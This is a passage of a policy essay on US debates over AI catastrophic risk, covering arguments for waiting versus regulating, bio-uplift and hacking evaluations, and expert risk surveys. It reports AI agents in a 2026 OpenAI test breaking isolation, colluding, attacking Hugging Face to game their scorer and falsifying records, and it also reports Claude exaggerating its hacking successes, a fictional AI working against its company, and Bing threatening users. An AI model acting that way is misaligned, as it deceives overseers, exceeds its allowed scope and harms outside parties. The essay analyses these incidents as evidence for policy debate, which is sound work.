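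Having several competing companies does little to prevent misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only one model that will give it, so protection is only as good as the weakest safeguards on the market. If each company has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure in its safeguards, and failures are independent, the chance that five companies all do so is about 59%. The companies might improve those odds by learning from each other's mistakes, or worsen them by hurrying to match each other's releases.

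Srinivasan's balance of power also depends on AI systems continuing to serve the people who run them, and safety advocates doubt that they will. He imagined "human/AI fusions", teams in which each AI serves the people it works with. Such teams may well check one another, but if companies can't control their AI systems, competition between the companies does nothing to fix that.

Rival AIs might also end up cooperating. *AI 2027 Response*, a critical commentary, notes that two AIs would in theory work together if they gained more from that than from competing. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems cooperate to build a shared successor. This scenario is fictional and nobody knows how likely it is, but it shows that a forecaster can expect several powerful AIs and still expect a disaster.

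Competition even helps to cause the disaster in Kokotajlo's story. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to shut it down until they understand what is happening. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese rival is two months behind. Without a rival so close, they would have had much less reason to carry on. SE Gyges, one of the scenario's critics, complained that the story makes it seem very important who builds superintelligence first. That is a fair complaint about the emphasis, which is fairly close to Sacks's view of the race.

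The close race Sacks celebrated makes a single winner less likely, leaves misuse at least as likely, and could push companies to take more risks in controlling their AI systems. He might reply that slowing down would let China win, but that is a claim about the race and doesn't make the danger any smaller.

### The "Orwellian" danger

In November 2025 Sacks offered a rival account of the risk, describing the real danger of AI as "Orwellian" surveillance and censorship. He had sketched the idea in August. The likeliest bad future, he wrote, was a "marriage of corporate and state power", in which a company's safety staff became a tool for government censorship. He compared this with what the Twitter Files had exposed. (These were internal documents about content moderation that Musk gave to journalists after he bought the company.)

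The risk that governments will use AI for surveillance and censorship deserves to be taken seriously, and a good case for it doesn't need superintelligence. Governments have spied on and censored their citizens for centuries, so the motive is well established, but a shortage of labour has limited them. Suppose a city of a million people sends 50 million messages a day, and an officer can read 200. The state needs 250,000 officers, and some of them will talk to journalists or refuse to do the work. If a language model read the same messages, at 100 words each and an assumed price of ten cents per million words, it would cost about $500 a day, and no officers would be reading the messages who could warn people. These numbers are made up, but the real ones would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

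Safety rules could also give a government some of the means to censor AI. If companies must register their models, submit them for testing and control what the models say, a government that wants to censor has fewer people to contact. Sacks argued that censorship is harder with several strong private companies than with one. That is probably right for informal pressure, but a law can bind all the companies at once.

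Many safety advocates share much of this fear, as Bengio's briefing to the Security Council showed. AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, lists concentration of power among the worries that lead its fictional White House to tighten control of OpenBrain. The two sides disagree about which danger is larger and what to do about it.

Sacks called his scenario the "most likely" dystopia but gave no probabilities. Even if he is right, a less likely outcome that would kill millions of people can still deserve more money and attention. His evidence, the Twitter Files, was about moderation on a social network. It shows how officials and a company can get too close, but not how AI would change the odds.

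The two accounts lead to different policies on open models. A model that people run on their own computers is a good defence against surveillance and censorship, because no company sees the questions and no official can change the answers. But that also means no company can notice or refuse a request for help with a weapon. People who fear the state most will want such models everywhere, while people who fear terrorists most will want limits on the strongest ones. Because of the four-month gap, both groups have to consider models nearly as good as the best.

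Governments could also reduce the Orwellian danger directly by limiting what officials may do with AI. Congress could bar agencies from using AI to search private messages without a warrant, or from telling companies what their models may say about politics. Sacks proposed no such limits in his August post. His own side also had views on what models should say, as NIST showed earlier in 2025 when it issued an instruction to reduce "ideological bias."

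## What evidence of catastrophic risk was there?

In his August post, David Sacks wrote almost nothing about misuse or loss of control. The evidence on both was fairly thin in 2025. Scientists had shown that AI was getting better at dangerous tasks, but not that it made a catastrophe easier to bring about in practice. Stronger evidence, which officials could not have known about in 2025, came in 2026 and was mixed. In one trial, AI gave beginners little help with laboratory work, while in other tests and incidents, AI systems carried out long cyberattacks largely by themselves.

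### What scientists agreed on in January 2025

The new administration had a summary of the evidence from its first weeks. Yoshua Bengio's panel published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with contributions from 96 experts, in January, before Vance spoke in Paris. Thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, and the American member, Saif Khan, worked at the Commerce Department, which Howard Lutnick soon took over. The British government started the project but agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and the report recommended no policies. Not all the contributors were alarmed about AI. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the report, and Arvind Narayanan, who advised on it, are Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that people overrate AI.

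The harms that the experts said had already happened included scams, fake sexual images, biased or unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. None of these is a catastrophe in the sense used here. Evidence was still emerging for other harms, including AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

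The panel reported that an AI system had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company had responded by raising its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. But the panel wrote that building such a weapon would still take substantial resources and expertise, and that the subject is hard to assess because governments keep much of the research secret. It also found that AI could handle hacking tasks of low and medium difficulty, but the panel couldn't tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

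The experts broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. They disagreed about whether humans would lose control of AI in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

In February 2025, an official could accurately have said that no existing AI system was able to escape human control and that a would-be bioterrorist still needed real skill, but scientists had not dismissed the danger.

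Bengio added a late note to the report because the evidence had changed since writing ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had announced test results for a new model, o3, which did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He wrote that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new risks. His panel published an update on capabilities and risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in October 2025, and a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in February 2026. Narayanan advised on both, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried than Narayanan is.

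### Precautions without proof

Anthropic runs its models under graded sets of safeguards. Its policy requires a stricter set once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, or once the company can't show that the model is well below that level. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model had run under the basic set. That month the company announced the next set for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

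The new measures were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filters checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked detailed help with such weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these measures. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the new model needed them, and that it might remove them if it didn't.

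OpenAI took a similar step in July, six days before the White House published its AI Action Plan. The company treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Both companies admitted they could no longer be confident that their newest models were safely below the danger line, but they hadn't shown that the models had crossed it. Their word alone is fairly weak evidence, since a company gains from looking careful and from making its products seem powerful. But the filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so the precautions are a little more convincing than the companies' statements.

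The officials didn't ignore biological risk, and the AI Action Plan included DNA screening. Lutnick also counted biosecurity among CAISI's "demonstrable risks", although Anthropic had just said it couldn't tell whether its own model was dangerous.

### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. The hackers broke into a small number of their targets.

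This was misuse of an American model by the sort of government Vance had warned about in Paris, so it supports that part of his speech. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because spying rarely kills many people and most of the attempts failed. Anthropic also found that Claude had exaggerated its successes, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. All the figures are the company's own, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check them.

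The report also came late in 2025, after all the main acts and statements by officials that year except Trump's December order against state AI laws.

### Can a chatbot help a beginner make a virus?

The most careful test of AI's biological risk took place in summer 2025, while the White House was finishing its AI Action Plan, but the results came out in February 2026. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The volunteers worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

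The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the volunteers to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That gap is far too small to show that AI made people worse, and it is no sign that AI made them better.

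Much of the other evidence in the trial favours the sceptics. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group thought less of AI by the end than they had in the second week, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier AI use was not associated with more success on the one task where the researchers could check this. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on exact genetic information. Before the trial, biologists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks, overestimating both the beginners and the AI.

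AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The clearest case was growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Among volunteers who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and less likely to be due to chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

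### What the trial can and can't rule out

A study that finds no clear difference may have been too small to detect one. If AI really doubled a beginner's chance of finishing the core tasks, from 6.6% to about 13%, you would expect about ten successes with AI and five without in a trial of this size, and chance could easily erase that gap. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size, and a 73% chance of detecting something close to a tripling. They had planned for far more people to succeed, which would have made a difference much easier to detect.

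The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could reduce the success rate or more than double it. The model puts the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. The researchers only turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

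The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. The chatbots tested included Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its extra safeguards. Volunteers could switch freely between models, so the trial did not measure the effect of Opus 4 alone, but a beginner would probably have gained little from it even without the safeguards. Officials who doubted in 2025 that chatbots were about to produce amateur bioterrorists have better support for that view now than they had then.

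A "modest" effect may still matter when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.1% chance each year that a beginner carries out an attack costing $10 trillion. If AI makes that 1.42 times as likely, the chance rises to 0.142%, and the expected loss rises by about $4 billion a year. But success at five tasks in a well-stocked laboratory may be a poor guide to success in a real attack, which would also require materials, money and secrecy. People can therefore read the same trial and disagree about whether to worry.

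The trial provides even less evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so a malicious expert may gain more than a student. They also warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because models are improving and users are getting better at using them.

### Hacking tests in 2026

The evidence on hacking became much stronger in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

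Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real attack needs many steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

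A month later, the institute reported that a newer version of the model took over the company network in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to be sure that six is better than the earlier version's three. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on the computers that run physical equipment, which no model had done before.

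The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI told Mythos Preview what to attack and gave it access to the network, which nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Attacks like these are far from a catastrophe, but a model that can break into computers that run physical equipment is more worrying than one that can only read a company's email.

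These results don't embarrass the officials much, since the AI Action Plan had already warned of AI-assisted hacking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with Redwood's chief scientist.

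OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway, not money or power. They seem to have attacked to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and not part of their task, but they still joined in. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

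The investigators also looked for attempts to falsify the record of what the agents had done. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Where agents gave a reason, it was always to trick the automatic scorer, never people.

The attack was at least a partial loss of control. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have struggled to stop them. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know what was happening, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, so they couldn't have stopped it at the time. But most of the activity subsided when the agents' runs ended, and nothing suggests that they could have kept going against OpenAI's wishes. Nobody died, and OpenAI had set the agents a hacking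 test, so they were expected to use hacking skills.

The attack weakens Srinivasan's idea that many AI systems would keep one another in check. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. But they were copies of a few models from one company, so we can't infer that rival companies' systems would cooperate as easily.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and read unedited transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One of them called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to the Bloomberg article.

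In 2025 officials could have known that models sometimes cheated on tests, because OpenAI's researchers had already caught one, but not that hundreds of agents would cooperate to cheat.

### How experts divide

Until 2026 the standard source on AI researchers' views was a 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published in the leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher estimates.

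The same group ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. Only about a tenth of the people approached took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true figures are lower. The median may well have risen since 2023, but the low response rate makes it hard to tell.

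For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in the spring of 2026 how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.1% and 2.4%.

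Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes the newest and weakest poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

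| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| SMARTmania, on a December 2024 survey | 1,489 respondents | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Insider.gr, on a spring 2026 survey | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
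| Insider.gr, on a spring 2026 survey | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | Median 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| Playtech, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI as a major risk within five years | 30.4% "very plausible" |

These results aren't directly comparable. The first two questions cover outcomes in which people permanently lose power over their future without anyone dying, which the Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out. Answers also depend on who is asked. At a Harvard event on the subject, where most of the audience presumably came because it interested them, the median answer to a question much like the 2023 one was between 40% and 60%.

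Even the superforecasters, the least worried group in these surveys, gave an estimate high enough to justify a very cheap precaution, though not an expensive one. A 0.1% chance of losing a tenth of the 8.3 billion people alive is equivalent, on average, to 830,000 deaths. Spread over the years to 2030, it is roughly two chances in 10,000 a year. That is twice the level at which Biden's reporting rule paid for itself on the government's own cost estimate, but far below the 1% a year needed if the true cost was 100 times higher.

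Some people inside the AI companies give much higher numbers. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times the superforecasters' figure for 2050, which was for a less severe outcome.

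These people know the technology better than almost anyone, but they are a self-selected group, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible is less likely to spend a career on it. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

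### Why the sceptics doubt it

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent sceptic. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, against 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and over 95% for Yudkowsky. LeCun has long argued that today's language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, building the systems that safety advocates fear will require a breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

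Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations are slow to change. They expect society to have time to adapt, and they think the best protection is often a barrier outside the AI system, such as better security software or a check on DNA orders. A person can accept this argument and still support much of what safety advocates want.

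Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and that predictions of extinction lack the detail for that. She has a point, since nobody can run the experiment and a 10% forecast of extinction isn't refuted if the world survives. But researchers can test parts of the story, and have tried to find out whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory and whether agents cooperate against instructions. The results mostly supported the sceptics on the first question but not on the second.

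Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks the biology is much harder than people imagine. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. The poor success rate of Hong's volunteers supports his view. The usual reply is that a much more capable AI wouldn't depend on confused students. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Scripps that such a system might trick a skilled person into doing the work. Nobody has tested that, and it would be hard to test safely.

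Much of the disagreement is therefore about systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger himself said that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Some of the less worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought human decisions would probably be the main cause if AI did contribute to deaths on that scale. But experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates when the institute asked them to assume rapid progress in AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the danger would be much smaller if progress were slow enough for society to adapt.

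## Does uncertainty about the risk justify waiting?

Much of the expert dispute about catastrophic risk concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so governments have to choose a policy before anyone can know who is right. In 2025 the Trump administration mostly chose to wait. Trump cancelled the order under which frontier developers had to file reports, Vance wanted governments to focus "now" on AI's opportunities, and Howard Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

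Although uncertainty is a good reason to delay rules that cost a lot or restrict what people may build, it is a poor reason to cancel a cheap rule meant to reduce that uncertainty. Some of the most careful defenders of waiting seem to agree.

Some Democrats also wanted to wait. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models. Several of the state's members of Congress, including the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules rooted in science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements alongside similar ones from academics and investors. Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger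 it adds beyond what is already possible with existing computers.

### The case for waiting

The R Street Institute defended Vance's Paris speech on the day he gave it by appealing to permissionless innovation, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the burden might belong there. An insurer can price car accidents because it has records of millions of them, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an agreed model of how one would happen, so forecasts of one are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

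Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of a catastrophically disobedient AI to the risk that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, which seemed to be about 2% in early 2025. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They think the true risk from disobedient AI could also turn out to be zero, and that research might tell us. Until then, they argue, a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

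Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, gave a more practical argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, after he left the White House. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early rules push a technology in a direction that later governments struggle to change. (Ball joined OpenAI in 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but he gave the interview before that.)

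Ball gave the example of memory. Future models might remember by rereading an enormous log of their past work, in which case today's approach to governing them would need little change. They might instead update themselves as they work, so that a model could change substantially after a regulator tested it. A rule written today could easily suit one design and be useless or harmful for the other. Ball would bet his own money on his view of the future, but he thinks 60% or 70% confidence is too little for a policy that affects millions of people.

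Ball makes exceptions. Quantum computers, if engineers can build large enough ones, will break much of today's encryption. Mathematicians know this in advance and have designed replacements, so governments were right to act early. Ball puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same group. This probably helps explain why the AI Action Plan has firm proposals on DNA orders and hacking but none on loss of control. The officials acted early where they thought they could already see the problem and a remedy.

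Ball also worries that interest groups could redirect a regulator's powers. A regulator set up to prevent pandemics might come under pressure from teachers' unions to protect their members' jobs from AI. Nevada and Illinois have already passed laws that stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which Ball attributes to interest-group politics.

Earlier alarms also seem to strengthen the case for waiting. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives older examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would originally have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions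 on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the encryption rules, and online banking now depends on encryption.

### What a quiet record can tell us

Ball told 80,000 Hours that there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. He's right, but this is weak evidence that the bill was unnecessary. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster and exploded after its tenth launch in 1986. If the chance of losing it had been 10% on every flight, it would still have had a 39% chance of surviving the first nine. Similarly, if AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which most people would be very unhappy with, five years without one would still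 be 95% likely.

The failed alarms are somewhat better evidence, because they show that experts and politicians tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the wrong hands. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent essay, so the fact that people were wrong to fear it is little reason to dismiss fears about current models.

Regulating too early is also easier to reverse than regulating too late, because a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't undo a pandemic. Ball would answer that rules are hard to get rid of in practice, and he has a point about laws and permanent agencies. But recent federal AI rules were removed quickly. Trump cancelled Biden's order after 15 months, and Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls, about four months after issuing it. The encryption rules that Kapoor and Narayanan cite were also repealed, though only after years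 of argument.

Delay can also make it harder to change course. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote for Newsom after his veto, points out that early design choices have lasting effects. If companies spend five years building products without keeping records of incidents, a later rule that requires records will be more expensive to follow.

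### Can a government act at the last moment?

Rob Wiblin, Ball's interviewer, raised the argument that a government may not get its rules and staff in place in time if it waits until the danger is visible, but can see how the rules work and correct them if it starts early. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to be reactive and that the American one certainly is.

The history of Biden's reporting rule supports Wiblin. Biden ordered the reports in October 2023, and Commerce still hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office nearly 15 months later. In August 2026, the best Chinese models, many of them free to download, trailed the best American ones by about four months. If officials began drafting a rule the day a dangerous ability appeared in a closed American model, and worked at the pace of Biden's rule, anyone could download a model with the same ability about a year before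 the rule was ready.

Presidents can act much faster in an emergency, as Trump did in June 2026 when his administration restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model. But Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid emergency orders above all. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They warn that governments which neglect slower, ordinary preparations will eventually have to take extraordinary action. Waiting for proof may therefore lead to the heavy-handed government that supporters of waiting fear.

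Legislators who disagree about whether models will ever help a beginner make a virus could compromise by agreeing in advance on what the government should do if a trial showed that they did. Anthropic's graded safeguards work somewhat like this. But it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed such a threshold, and in May 2025 Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own model had. A government would need test results from several companies to do better, so even this compromise depends on companies reporting them.

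### Rules that collect evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason not to delay labelling, because nobody can learn what is in the food unless its makers have to disclose it.

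They list 15 labelling-style policies. For example, a government could make developers register their largest models, report serious incidents, assess risks before release, describe how they protect a model from theft, and document whether they have a way to shut it down. Officials could adopt any of these policies without first deciding which danger is real.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it began threatening users in February 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper's group also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down safety concerns, since a plaintiff's lawyer may find them. Ford lost a case in 1981 partly because of what its staff had written. So a firm that looks hard for dangers and records them can end up worse off than one that doesn't look.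 Requiring every firm to keep records removes that disadvantage.

Here the case for waiting differs from the officials' policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which they think would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Their asteroid comparison supports this too, since astronomers could settle the question of YR4 only because they had telescopes and used them. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, a narrower California bill built around transparency. He told 80,000 Hours that he changed his mind partly because OpenAI's o1 model, which reasons through a problem before answering, showed him how quickly AI's abilities were about to improve.

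Trump signed a law in 2019 that requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence for their policies. An administration that applied the same principle to AI could have rewritten Biden's reporting rule, for example by dropping the computing threshold, which Ball thinks will become outdated.

Critics say that reporting rules are a burden and lead to heavier regulation. Casper's group answers the first complaint by noting that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this reporting. On the second, they reply that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the reports persuaded people, which is how a democracy should work. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address Ball's worry that an office with legal powers over AI companies would attract groups who care about something else. A reporting office with no power to stop a release would probably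 be less attractive to those groups, though its powers could grow.

Casper's group are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. They print three unattributed quotations, about tobacco, the climate and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is uncomfortable, and a former head of research at British American Tobacco called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". But by 1965 doctors had large studies of smokers' deaths, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe. The group also complain that five of the 17 researchers who signed a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy had ties to industry that the article didn't disclose. This complaint is about motive, so it's a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't refute its argument.

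### Small firms and existing law

Vance and the R Street Institute both said that restricting AI would favour established companies. This is true of some rules, such as licensing, because a company with 200 lawyers would get a licence sooner than a company with none. Narayanan and Kapoor add that licensing would leave the economy relying on a handful of models, so that one flaw could affect everyone, as computer worms did when they spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Exempting small developers wouldn't entirely protect small firms, because many build products on open models from larger companies, and a limit on releasing those models would hurt them even if the law exempted them.

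A reporting rule can avoid most of the problem by exempting small firms, as Biden's did. It was estimated to cover at most 15 companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before Ball joined the White House staff, argue that rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball suggests defining "large" by research spending, which firms already track for tax. The rules would then cover a large company that builds its models carelessly but not a startup with a capable model.

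Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, has argued for a system closer to the way regulators approve medicines. In a debate with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast, Ball doubted that a company would release a model dangerous enough to need such a system and worried about the side effects of licensing. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against Ball's first point, because it began in OpenAI's own test and didn't depend on a release.

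Business groups also argue that existing law covers most harms. Richards wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that new AI rules should rely "primarily on existing laws" and warned against a patchwork of state regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk industries have regulators whose rules apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Such rules would still apply to a hospital that harmed a patient with a faulty program. Ball notes that judges have so far declined to throw out some injury lawsuits against AI companies.

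Relying on lawsuits seems largely right for ordinary harms, but it works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $300 billion takes a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $3 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it 3% of the incentive it should have to avoid the risk. Ball admits that lawsuits work badly against deliberate attacks. He joked that if a terrorist is liable for a pandemic, "I look forward to suing them", and said that AI companies have some responsibility to guard against well-known dangers.

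### How likely does disaster have to be?

The earlier break-even arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. A rule is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*. The chance of disaster (*p*) and the rule's cost (*C*) are now yearly figures. In this invented example, the loss (*L*) is $1 trillion, and each cell gives the yearly chance of disaster above which the rule is worth its cost.

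| Share of the danger the rule removes (*r*) | Rule costs $100 million a year | Rule costs $1 billion a year | Rule costs $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% | Never pays |

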